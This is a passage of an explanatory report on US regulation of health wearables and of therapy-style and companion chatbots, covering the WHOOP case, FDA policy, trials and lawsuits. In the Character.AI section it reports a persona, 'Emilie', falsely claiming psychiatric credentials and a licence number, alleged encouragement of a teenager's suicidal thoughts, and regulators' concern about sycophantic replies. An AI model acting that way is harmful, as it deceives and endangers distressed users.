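In August 2025 WHOOP said it would not disable the feature, Bloomberg Law reported in *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). Covington notes that the FDA then issued a public safety communication repeating the letter's position. Apple and the blood pressure company Aktiia obtained FDA clearance for their own products. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Warning Letter to Fitness Wearable Sponsor Signals Increased Agency Focus* (2025), took the letter as a sign that the agency was paying more attention to wellness products.

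The FDA could have asked a court to stop the sales. Instead, it issued the revised wellness policy on 6 January 2026, the same day as new guidance on clinical decision software. WHOOP's chief executive, Will Ahmed, had campaigned publicly for the feature, and the company had appealed to Kennedy. Karow had doubted that the lobbying would work and later admitted being wrong, though nobody has shown that it caused the policy change.

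The FDA's *Closeout Letter* (2026), dated 17 June, cites changes to the feature and its labelling, along with the updated policy, and states that the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for the product "as modified". The FDA did not list the changes. In January, Karow had found that WHOOP had dropped its "medical grade" and "clinical grade" claims for the feature but seemed to have changed little else. *FDA drops Whoop warning letter over blood pressure feature* (Reuter, 2026) reported that the changes met the FDA's requirements for wellness devices.

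The FDA promised not to enforce the rules against the feature, but it did not concede that the feature had never been a device. As a result, no court has tested the agency's argument about inherent association, and the agency has not withdrawn it. Other companies can cite the policy, but the letter covers only WHOOP's feature in its present form.

### What the policy of January 2026 changed

The FDA left its 2019 tests for claims and risk as they were. What it added concerns non-invasive sensors, such as those that shine light into the skin to follow changes in blood flow. A company may now use them to report blood pressure, blood oxygen or glucose as wellness data if it meets these conditions:

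- the sensor does not pierce the skin, and the company does not intend the readings for screening, diagnosing, monitoring or managing a disease;
- the advertising, labels and screens do not mention specific diseases or diagnostic thresholds;
- the product does not prompt users to take a specific clinical action or guide their treatment;
- the company does not claim clinical accuracy or "medical grade" quality, or offer the product as a substitute for an authorised device;
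- the company has validated any values that resemble those doctors use.

One of the new examples looks very much like WHOOP's product. It is a wrist-worn device for assessing "activity and recovery" that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure. The FDA calls it a low-risk wellness product as long as the blood pressure values are validated and the company does not imply a medical use. A glucose sensor in another example does not qualify because its tiny needles pierce the skin, even though its maker tells people with diabetes not to use it.

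| | 2019 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse during exercise | Covered | Covered |
| Blood pressure from a light sensor | Not mentioned; the FDA treated it as a device function in 2025 | Covered, on the conditions above |
| Blood oxygen | Not mentioned; the FDA said separately that it could be wellness data | Covered, on the conditions above |
| Blood glucose | Not mentioned; the FDA required clearance for continuous monitors | Covered only if the sensor does not pierce the skin |
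| Message suggesting a visit to a doctor after an unusual reading | Not mentioned | Covered, if it names no disease, clinical threshold or treatment |
| Neurostimulation to improve memory | Not low risk | Not low risk |

The rule on messages to users can have the odd result that a wellness product gives a warning without the information that would explain it. At an FDA town hall about the policy, an official gave the example of a resting heart rate of 100 beats per minute, the accepted clinical threshold for tachycardia (an abnormally fast heartbeat). A product may notify a user who reaches that rate, say that the rate was high, and suggest checking with a doctor. It should not state the threshold, name the condition, or use colours or sounds that mark the reading as abnormal.

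The official also said that wellness products whose makers mention a disease "do not perform non-invasive sensing". A diet app can therefore advertise that it may help people live well with high blood pressure, but a wristband that measures blood pressure cannot.

The policy guards against false reassurance mainly by requiring companies to validate their readings, but this requirement is rather weak. The official said that the FDA sets "no specific requirements" for validation. Companies can run their own tests, and the agency encourages but does not require them to publish the results. In *General Wellness or Medical Device?*, Sullivan, Shlesinger and colleagues (2026) criticise the lack of minimum standards and warn of a two-tier market that confuses consumers. Covington notes a practical difficulty for honest companies, which have to validate their readings but may not advertise them as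 clinically accurate.

### Real loosening or a restatement of practice

FDA staff presented the revision as a clarification, and one said at the town hall that the policy's "basic tenets" were unchanged. In Pratt (2026), *FDA signals softer stance on health devices*, Thomas Kingsley, a physician who directs applied AI at UCLA Health, similarly calls the changes "relatively modest" and says they formally align the policy with how the FDA already treated these products. He is right about many wearables, since companies were already selling sleep, pulse and blood oxygen tracking as wellness features.

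Covington calls the FDA's change on blood pressure a "notable course correction". In July 2025 the agency told WHOOP that "providing blood pressure estimation is not a low-risk function". In January 2026 it wrote that measuring blood pressure with a light sensor on the wrist "does not pose a risk to the safety of users". The removal of WHOOP's "medical-grade" claims does not easily explain the change, because the FDA had said in 2025 that the feature's design alone was enough to make it a device.

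The FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, told Fox Business that under the policy, companies could offer products that were "simply providing information" without FDA regulation. The oncologist Jorge Nieva welcomed the policy, telling Pratt that the federal government did not need to regulate fitness trackers or relaxation apps.

The FDA published the original policy as a draft in 2015 and finalised it in 2016, but it issued the 2026 revision directly as a final document. The public can comment on the new text at any time, but the agency may not act on the comments until it next revises the document. David Cutler, a family doctor quoted by Pratt, suspects that the FDA may have missed some effects on public health as a result. Companies that had paid for clearance of their own blood pressure products also had no formal chance to object.

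### Skating the line

WHOOP's approach was not new. Simon, Shachar and Cohen (2022), in *Skating the line between general wellness products and regulated devices*, describe companies that start on the wellness side of the boundary, where costs are lower, and sometimes cross it later. They do not mean the phrase as an accusation and claim no knowledge of any company's motives. Their examples suggest several ways of doing it:

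- Happify built up users and data with a wellness app. When the FDA relaxed its rules for psychiatric apps during the pandemic, the company launched a prescription product for depression and anxiety.
- Fitbit obtained clearance for a heart-rhythm function on its watch while reporting blood oxygen as a wellness metric that users should not rely on for medical purposes.
- Headspace attracted a large audience to its meditation app and then merged with Ginger, which offers therapists and psychiatrists.
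- The maker of a seizure diary for people with epilepsy added an algorithm to detect seizures in its second version.

WHOOP's position was closest to Fitbit's, with cleared and uncleared features on the same wrist.

Simon and colleagues see benefits in this. A small company can find out whether people want its product before paying for a review, and can improve it with data from users. If every wellness product needed review, large companies would cope better than start-ups. The drawbacks are that more unsafe or useless products reach the market, and that companies collect a great deal of personal data, which can help a dominant firm keep out rivals. They favour leaving plenty of unregulated space, perhaps with some monitoring of start-ups that expect to seek clearance later.

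They also describe how a company can add functions one at a time until its wellness product works like a medical device, though no single step is large enough to justify intervention. The FDA did not have this problem with WHOOP, because the company had added a familiar medical measurement in one step. Such a step would be harder to find in a product that changes through many small software updates.

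### What the FDA can do with the boundary

The FDA treated WHOOP's feature as a device despite the company's disclaimers, so the agency can disregard a label when it chooses. But it did not do this for most of the products in the previous section, and it changed its policy before any court had considered the argument in WHOOP's case.

The change may also help sellers of brain stimulators. In 2025 the FDA cited its active regulation of blood pressure monitors as evidence that WHOOP's feature was not low risk. It still regulates blood pressure devices with medical uses, but it now accepts a wristband that measures blood pressure for wellness. Flow could cite this as a precedent for the Halo, whose hardware the FDA regulates only when Flow sells it for depression. The FDA kept a memory stimulator as an example of a product that is not low risk, which weakens Flow's case, but it could remove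 that example too.

Some in medicine want the agency to rely less on claims. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, argues that consumers rarely notice the distinctions regulators make and often take a dashboard of health data as a sign of medical validation. *Experts question need for more regulatory scrutiny of digital wellness devices* (Craven, 2026) reports both Whyte's view and that of Gregory Curfman, executive editor of *JAMA*, who thinks regulators should reserve strict rules for cases that clearly need them.

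FDA official Angela Krueger signed both the warning to WHOOP and the letter that closed the case eleven months later. In between, WHOOP changed its product and some of its wording, and the FDA changed a guidance document that it can revise again, but Congress did not change the definition of a device.

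## Therapy-style chatbots sold as wellness apps

The FDA could object to a specific output of WHOOP's wristband, a number that doctors also use, whereas a therapy-style chatbot produces conversation. Most of these chatbots draw on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which a patient learns to notice the thoughts that worsen a low mood, test them and act differently. Therapists use CBT to treat depression and anxiety disorders, but self-help books teach the same exercises to anyone who feels stressed. A company can therefore plausibly describe its CBT chatbot as treatment or as self-help.

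### Woebot's attempt at authorisation

Woebot Health tried to make its chatbot a medical product. The company's founder, the psychologist Alison Darcy, released Woebot in 2017. Its software identified the rough topic of a user's message, then picked a reply that the company's staff had written in advance. In a small trial that year, Darcy and colleagues randomly assigned 70 students to two weeks of either Woebot or an electronic book about depression. Symptoms of depression fell more in the Woebot group, and anxiety fell in both groups.

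Woebot Health then worked towards FDA authorisation for versions that would treat particular illnesses. In 2021 the agency gave breakthrough status to the company's eight-week programme for postpartum depression, but Woebot never received authorisation. Meanwhile, it offered its general app to the public without review, as its competitors did. It closed the app on 30 June 2025, after about 1.5 million people had used it.

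Darcy told the health news outlet STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT, had added to the problem, because AI was moving faster than the FDA, which had not worked out how to regulate LLMs. Woebot's scripted replies probably seemed stiff beside those of newer chatbots, but rebuilding it on an LLM would have meant entering a review with no settled requirements.

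This is the founder's own account, and competition from free general assistants may also have mattered. The law did not force the app to close. Companies that offered similar exercises under a wellness label stayed in business without paying for the trials and paperwork that authorisation requires.

### How the wellness apps describe themselves

Earkick, whose chatbot appears as a cartoon panda, has changed how it describes the app at least twice. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the company at first avoided the word "therapist", then adopted it when users started writing it in reviews, so that the app would show up in searches. That September, after several states had passed laws on AI therapy, Earkick dropped the medical language. Its website changed the description from "Your empathetic AI counselor, equipped to support your mental health journey" to "chatbot for self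 care".

Ash, a newer app from the start-up Slingshot AI, uses a generative model that the company developed for psychology. Slingshot told the FDA in written comments that it aims to provide "general wellness by making mental health support more accessible". According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the company's psychologist Thomas Hull described Ash as support for stress and relationship problems. When a committee member asked how Slingshot separates wellness from medical use, Hull pointed to repeated notices that the app cannot diagnose and that users must pair it with professional care. Hull had also argued that unmet need is driving people to generative AI, but many people with that need have no professional care to pair with the app.

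The wording for an authorised product is much narrower. The FDA cleared Rejoyn, a prescription app, for use alongside care from a clinician to treat symptoms of major depressive disorder in adults aged 22 and over who already take an antidepressant.

Some apps fall between these two positions because the FDA considers them devices but does not enforce its device requirements on them. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), a briefing paper for its advisers, gives the example of an app that offers a "skill of the day" to people with a diagnosed psychiatric condition, for use when their anxiety rises. The agency regards such software as low risk, so a company may offer simple coping techniques even to psychiatric patients without review. But someone wrote those skills beforehand and could check them, whereas an LLM writes a new reply every time,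 and the paper notes that generative products can give "unbounded outputs". It does not specify whether a chatbot teaching the same skills would also count as low risk.

### What the trials show

The best-known evidence that a generative chatbot can relieve symptoms comes from Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built. Nicholas Jacobson, one of the researchers, told the FDA's committee that the team first trained models on peer-support forums and psychotherapy transcripts, but the models' replies were unsafe or ineffective. The team trained the later version on CBT conversations that experts had written.

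Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues published a randomised trial of Therabot in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. They enrolled 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 of them used Therabot and the other 104 stayed on a waiting list. The researchers compared questionnaire scores at the start, after four weeks and after eight.

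| Average fall in symptom score | Therabot, 4 weeks | Waiting list, 4 weeks | Therabot, 8 weeks | Waiting list, 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 6.1 | 2.6 | 7.9 | 4.2 |
| Anxiety | 2.3 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Eating and weight concerns | 9.8 | 1.7 | 10.2 | 3.7 |

These differences are large for a psychological treatment. Researchers often report such results as an effect size and consider 0.8 large. The effect size is the difference between the groups divided by the spread of scores, and for depression it was between 0.85 and 0.90. Participants used Therabot for more than six hours on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients rate their bond with human therapists.

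Supporters of these apps often cite another figure from the trial, a 51% fall in depression symptoms among Therabot's users compared with their own starting scores. People on the waiting list, who received nothing, also improved, by a little over half as much.

Even that difference may overstate the software's benefit, because people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, while people with a new chatbot expect it to help. The FDA notes in its briefing paper that behavioural health studies typically use a sham or an active comparison because they have a high placebo response. In Flow's depression trial, patients with the sham headset improved about three-quarters as much as those with the working one.

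The researchers also monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times over a participant's safety, for example when someone expressed suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. The trial therefore tested a carefully trained chatbot, supervised by staff and used by volunteers for a month. It shows that software of this kind can work, which was in doubt before, but provides little evidence about whether an app with a different model, different training data and no staff monitoring would work.

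The evidence for the apps on sale is weaker. Slingshot followed Ash users for ten weeks and reported that 72% felt less lonely, 75% felt more socially supported and four in five were more hopeful and engaged with their lives. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many would have felt better anyway. A wellness company may also mention all of these outcomes freely, since none is a disease.

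A company can sell an app under a wellness label without evidence that it works, and the label can even discourage the company from collecting any. If Slingshot ran a rigorous trial and showed that Ash relieves depression, advertising the result would make Ash a medical device. Such a company has more commercial reason to measure hope and loneliness than depression.

### The committee's hypothetical chatbots

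On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, how it should assess generative AI for mental health. The chair, Ami Bhatt, limited the discussion to products whose makers intend them to diagnose, treat or prevent a mental health condition, which left out most of the products people were using. In its briefing paper, the FDA acknowledged that most mental health apps on the market are consumer wellness products it has not reviewed.

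The committee considered a hypothetical LLM chatbot that mimics a conversation with a human therapist, for adults who are not in therapy to use alone at home. In the scenario, a doctor has diagnosed a patient with major depressive disorder, and stress is making the patient tearful. The patient keeps refusing therapy but will try software, so the doctor prescribes the chatbot.

Members saw real benefits, especially for people in rural areas or others with little access to care. Their conditions were demanding, though. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), they wanted:

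- a full evaluation by a clinician before any prescription, including a check for other causes such as substance use;
- a plan agreed in advance for what happens if symptoms get worse;
- trials that count missed warning signs and harms, preferably without a waiting list as the comparison;
- monitoring after release, with information about the patient's use going back to the prescriber;
- a label stating that the chatbot is not a human therapist, with warnings about overuse.

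The objection to using waiting lists as comparators applies to the Therabot trial. John Torous, a psychiatrist on the committee, wanted agreement on a comparator, which might be a medication, a walk or a chatbot that talks about something non-medical. He also proposed assuming the worst about each chatbot until its maker proves otherwise.

The FDA then loosened the scenario in three steps. First, the company would sell the chatbot over the counter to people already diagnosed with depression. The chatbot would then diagnose and treat depression by itself in people who had symptoms but had seen no clinician. Finally, it would handle several conditions related to sadness, for users who might have no disorder and simply feel sad.

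The panel members liked the over-the-counter version much less. *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* (Craven, 2025) reports that psychiatrist Wayne Goodman said it "would make me very nervous" and that he would limit it to mild depression. Omer Liran of Cedars-Sinai noted that the chatbot would not call emergency services for a user at risk of self-harm, who would have to seek help alone. Ray Dorsey, from a research institute in New York, wanted years of safety data on thousands of people, because hundreds of thousands would use the product. Members also wanted researchers independent of the company to run the trials.

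The committee's members were most worried about children. Bhatt said the question left them "a little bit speechless". They asked for large trials run by specialists, a separate design for each age group and limits on screen time. They also wanted a clear line between wellness and medical care for young users, so that a product would not move from one to the other.

In the last over-the-counter scenario, someone who feels sad but has no diagnosis talks to a chatbot without a clinician, much as people already use wellness apps. Jessica Jackson, of the charity Mental Health America, told the committee that the over-the-counter version sounded more like a wellness app than a therapy device, and that the FDA would first have to define therapy. The committee members asked for years of data before a company could sell such a chatbot as a treatment for depression. A company that offered much the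 same chatbot for difficult days, without mentioning depression, would not need to supply any data.

The advice does not bind the FDA, which had told members in its briefing paper that it was not proposing a policy change.

### Whether the wellness label is right

*Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices*, published by the libertarian magazine Reason in December 2025, defends the wellness label. It argues that mental health chatbots fall outside the legal definition of a device because they offer coping skills, mindfulness exercises and CBT-style reframing without claiming to treat anyone. It agrees that apps that do make that claim, such as Rejoyn, should face a higher standard. For the rest, it argues, device rules would add fees, paperwork and delay to a cheap service that is available at any hour, in a country short of mental health professionals. It also points to voluntary safeguards, including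 the experts Slingshot consults and other AI companies' work on recognising distress.

Much of this is sound. The reading of the law matches the FDA's usual practice and the statutory exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software. Woebot's history supports the point about cost better than Reason's example, an annual registration fee of $11,423, which is small compared with the price of a clinical trial. Leaving these apps unreviewed may also be safer, because if review drove specialised apps off the market, many of their users would probably turn to general assistants not designed for therapy.

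Other parts of Reason's argument are weaker. The article cites Therabot's 51% as evidence that wellness chatbots help people, but the trial tested Therabot as a treatment, measuring whether symptoms fell in people whose symptoms were clinically significant. The result supports commercial apps only if it carries over to them, as the article implies, and in that case those apps treat depression whatever their makers claim. Reason also argues that the chatbots do not tailor specific medical interventions to the user, yet a generative chatbot adapts every reply to what the person has just written. The committee was discussing products that a company intends as treatments, so Reason overstates how close the FDA had come to regulating other chatbots.

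Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, a non-profit, had already criticised the distinction between wellness tools and mental health devices at the November hearing. She testified that the two overlap and that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. A company may sincerely build an app for stress, and someone who uses it for stress may later become suicidal while the app's label stays the same. Zuckerman also doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed a warning to seek it, which is a problem for Slingshot's reliance on notices.

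Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the FDA about a grey area of products that companies market one way and people use another. The research institute Data & Society wrote in its *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* that LLMs "regularly function as mental health tools", which complicates the notion of intended use. The FDA concedes in its briefing paper that the mixture of devices and wellness apps confuses users.

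Zuckerman's objection shows that the label is a poor guide to risk, but not where a better line would go. Someone in crisis may use almost any product that people turn to when they are unhappy, including a diary or a meditation recording. The FDA could extend its argument about WHOOP's blood pressure feature to some chatbots, on the grounds that a structured course of CBT is inherently associated with treating depression. The chatbot company would reply that bookshops sell such courses too. That reply is weaker for a chatbot that conducts something like a therapy session than for one that suggests an exercise, and the FDA has not said where between the two it would step in.

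Michael Abrams of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen wanted rigorous trials before any AI therapy tool reaches patients, and warned that the FDA too often approves first and looks for problems later. He added that once the agency authorises an autonomous chatbot, its maker may cite the authorisation to defend itself when an injured user seeks compensation. A weak review could therefore leave users less protected than no review.

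### The discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. Many companies had expected draft guidance to follow the committee meeting. According to the agency's web page, the paper is neither guidance nor a proposed change of policy, and it does not address whether the FDA has the legal powers to do what the paper discusses.

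The FDA sketches a way to rank the risk of generative AI on two axes. The first is what the software does, for which *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels: giving information without directing anyone, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting entirely by itself. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) contrasts a score for the future risk of heart trouble, which directs nobody, with an instruction to seek emergency care. The second axis is how much harm could result if someone relies on a wrong answer, from limited to severe. The FDA is considering whether to ask for more testing and closer monitoring as risk rises along both axes.

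The first axis is fairly easy to apply to a therapy-style chatbot. A list of relaxation exercises is information, while advice to stop taking an antidepressant directs an action. The second axis is harder to apply because it depends on the user. "Take some time alone this weekend" is harmless advice for someone who is tired but possibly dangerous for someone who is thinking about suicide. Developers can control what a chatbot recommends more easily than who uses it, so the same product could rank as low risk for most users and high risk for a few whom the company cannot identify in advance.

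The FDA would test products somewhat like the medical profession tests doctors. A developer would first run the chatbot through standard sets of questions and cases, then confirm the results in conditions closer to real use, such as conversations with people playing patients. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, who advises device companies, thinks the FDA has been reluctant to do this in practice. Zuckerman had told the committee that an understaffed agency would struggle to monitor products that change so often.

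None of this applies unless the chatbot is a medical device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls this a threshold issue for many developers. The FDA acknowledges that some or all of the generative AI functions now in use in healthcare "may not be functions that are the focus of FDA's device regulatory oversight", but it does not say which ones. Companies that sell wellness chatbots therefore cannot tell from the discussion paper whether it covers their products. The FDA also does not explain how positions on the two axes correspond to the three device classes.

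Covington warns that formal policy may be months or years away. The FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance came years later.

The comment period closed on 19 October. *GenAI*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), counts more than 500 submissions with widely differing advice, and Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) lists patients, healthcare providers and device companies among the commenters. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes. It also asks the FDA not to use the word "device" for software outside the statutory definition, which would keep wellness apps outside the new framework. Patient groups, however, have called for broader oversight during the FDA's wider discussions of mental health technology,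 according to MedTech Dive.

### The pilot, and what the FDA has authorised

*Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026) reports that the FDA's list of authorised AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries on 29 September 2026, none of them a generative AI product for a mental health condition. The page belongs to an app company, Veisund, and overlooks the August discussion paper, but MedTech Dive also reported that month that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA still clears other mental health software. In July 2026 it cleared Motivista, a non-conversational prescription app for some symptoms of schizophrenia.

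Some patients can nevertheless receive AI therapy with the FDA's explicit consent. The agency runs a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) for several kinds of digital devices, some of which use generative AI. It works alongside ACCESS, a programme in which Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, pays for improvements in chronic illness. According to the FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), the agency does not intend to enforce certain requirements, such as premarket authorisation, for the companies it selects. In return, they must collect and report data on how patients fare. The FDA says it has not yet evaluated whether the devices work for the uses in the pilot.

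The FDA chose the first participant in its pilot, the glucose monitor company Dexcom, in July 2026, and has since added three more. Two of them treat depression and anxiety. Limbic, a London company, offers Unpacked, in which an AI voice agent conducts 20-minute CBT sessions by telephone. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot*, clinicians review the content of the sessions, receive real-time safety alerts and can take over. Limbic submitted more than 100 pages of documents to join the pilot, including nine peer-reviewed studies. SonderMind, from Denver, has an app for use alongside therapy or medication. The app is not for people with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder.

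Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, told Fierce Healthcare that existing rules "were not written for generative AI in healthcare", much as Darcy had complained a year earlier. The pilot lets Limbic treat patients openly while it gathers evidence for a later application, which Woebot could not do. But it covers only companies the FDA has picked, for patients in one Medicare programme.

| | Ash | Unpacked | Rejoyn |
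|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose the company states | General wellness, including stress and relationships | CBT for depression or anxiety | Symptoms of major depressive disorder |
| Who can use it | Consumers | Medicare patients in ACCESS | Adults on antidepressants, by prescription |
| Clinician's role | None required; notices advise professional care | Reviews sessions and can take over | Prescribes it and manages the patient's care |
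| FDA position | Sold as wellness, without review | Chosen for the pilot; authorisation not enforced | Cleared |
| Duty to report outcomes or harms to the FDA | None, if it is a wellness product | Yes, outcome data under the pilot | Yes, serious injuries, as for other devices |

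## Companion chatbots that users treat as therapists

The makers of Ash and Earkick sell their apps as wellness products but say openly that people use them for their mental health. Companies that make companion chatbots promise entertainment or friendship instead, so their products are even further from the legal definition of a device than wellness apps, though many users bring the same troubles to the chatbots.

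### How Character.AI and Replika present themselves

Character.AI is a website and app where people chat with "characters", personas that all run on Character Technologies' large language model. The company called Character.AI an AI "entertainment platform" in court papers, according to *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), a report from Bot Mutiny, a website that follows AI disputes. Users create characters by giving each one a personality, and can publish them for other people to talk to. The service has more than 18 million characters and more than 20 million monthly users. Some characters are cartoon figures or celebrities. *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, adds that others could present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors.

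Replika, which the company Luka launched in 2017, gives each user one companion to name and get to know. Luka sells it mainly as a friend, and paying users can make it a romantic partner.

Neither company needs to mention depression for its product to appeal to someone who is depressed. Users talk with the same character for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange, as TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reported. A returning user can pick up where the last conversation stopped. A character with the word "therapist" in its description will reply like one from the first message. Replies tend to be warm and come at any hour. People also look for this continuity, sympathy and patience in a therapist.

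### "Emilie" and the Pennsylvania lawsuit

On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies over one such character. The details below are allegations from the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026).

A state investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and found a large number of characters. He picked "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether Emilie could assess if medication might help, it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor."

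The chatbot later claimed to have a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and registration as a psychiatrist in Britain. When the investigator asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there too, mentioned "a stint in Philadelphia" and gave a licence number, PS306189, which is not valid for practising medicine in the state.

A chatbot playing a psychiatrist can make up a licence number without anyone at the company having planned it. A language model continues a text in whatever way its training makes likely. If the text describes a psychiatrist and a patient asks for a licence number, a likely continuation is a number.

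By 17 April 2026 the platform had recorded about 45,500 user interactions with Emilie. That is a count of interactions, not people, and some users were probably playing a game. It doesn't show how many wanted help or believed they were talking to a doctor.

Pennsylvania's case against Character Technologies relies on the state's Medical Practice Act rather than device law. The Act forbids practising medicine, or offering to, without a licence, and the state argues that the company breaks this law by letting a character pose as a licensed doctor. The Act lets the state ask a court for an injunction without showing that anyone was injured. In a device case, the state or the FDA would have had to establish what the company intends its product for, and the company could readily answer that it is for entertainment.

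Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro's administration also asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the conduct while the case proceeds. It called the suit the first of its kind announced by a governor. The state had already set up a 12-member task force and a way for the public to report chatbots that may be practising without a licence. Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors* noted that Texas had opened an investigation into characters posing as mental health professionals.

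The company responded that it displays "robust disclaimers" telling users not to rely on characters for professional advice. Those disclaimers are general, whereas the chatbot claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence when asked directly. The FDA did not accept that WHOOP's disclaimers outweighed the design of its blood pressure feature, but no court has decided how much a disclaimer counts when a chatbot contradicts it.

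News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no ruling in the case. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October. A bankruptcy filing pauses most lawsuits against a company, but federal law exempts suits by governments enforcing their regulatory powers.

Roee Amir, Vardit Ravitsky and Glenn Cohen argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI* that even a win for Pennsylvania would settle little. Licensing law covers both claiming to be a doctor and doing a doctor's work, but Pennsylvania objects only to the claims and does not allege that the chatbot's replies were clinically wrong. This made the case easier to bring, but a company can comply by preventing its characters from claiming credentials. Companies already had reason to do this, and the case gives them more.

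To act against a chatbot that claims no licence, a state would have to argue that the conversation itself was medical practice. This is difficult in mental health, where therapists both diagnose and treat through conversation. With a human therapist, an appointment, a fee or a clinic usually shows that an encounter is treatment. A chatbot is always available for a flat subscription, and people use it for homework and jokes as well as to talk about their distress.

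Amir and colleagues expect cases as blatant as Emilie's to be outliers, but they were not rare in 2025. The psychiatrist Andrew Clark tested ten chatbots for *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025), and three presented themselves as licensed therapists, two of them personas on Character.AI. Amir and colleagues' main point still holds, however. Pennsylvania's legal theory avoids the question of intended use, but it depends on wording almost as much as device law does. If Character Technologies deleted "Doctor of psychiatry" and blocked talk of licences, the same model could still discuss the same symptoms with the same person.

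### The families' lawsuits

Families have sued Character Technologies on grounds that did not depend on a chatbot's claims about itself. Megan Garcia filed the best-known case in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She sued the company, its two founders, Google and Google's parent, Alphabet, alleging that the app had caused his death. State attorneys general later summarised the suit as alleging that a chatbot drew the boy into an emotionally dependent and sexually exploitative relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts.

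The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim, and that an app is not a product under liability law. Moen (2026) reviewed the court records in *ai chatbot lawsuits* and reports that on 20 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress and removed Alphabet from the case, but let the other claims proceed. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, although she agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. She also held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app, such as an alleged lack of age checks and reporting tools, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it.

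In product liability cases, courts generally ask whether a design was unreasonably dangerous in the uses a maker could foresee, so calling the product entertainment is a weaker defence than it is in device law. Conway's distinction between the app and the ideas in it is harder to apply to a companion, because much of the alleged harm came through what the characters wrote. A trial might have clarified the matter, but in January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle. A wider settlement with other families followed, and in October the courts dismissed Garcia's case and three others, from Texas, Colorado and New York, barring the families from suing again on the same claims. The terms of Garcia's settlement do not appear in the court file.

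Moen found that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. A settlement is not an admission of liability, and it does not clear the company either. The suits did put pressure on Character Technologies. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reports that in 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, a step it called "extraordinary". Device law did not require this change.

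### Federal and state regulators

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots on 11 September 2025. It ordered seven companies to provide information: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Luka, the maker of Replika, was not among them. The FTC issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand answers without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It asked how the companies test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers, make money from users' engagement, develop and approve characters, and inform users and parents about risks. The FTC did not have to decide whether any of the chatbots was a medical device, so its questions apply whether a chatbot is presented as a friend, a game or a wellness app.

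Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies and its founders on 8 January 2026, alleging deceptive practices and the exploitation of children's data. No other attorney general had sued the company by mid-October. California Insider reported that a group of state attorneys general also wrote to AI developers, asking them to test models before release for replies that feed delusions and for "sycophantic" replies, which flatter or agree with a user too readily. The letter also asked companies to keep safety decisions separate from revenue decisions.

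The bankruptcy gave the states a new way to influence the product. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company explained its filing of 12 October by "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and wanted to sell the business under a court's supervision. Two days later a large group of attorneys general told the court what they would expect of a buyer. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarises their conditions, which included:

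- removing characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers;
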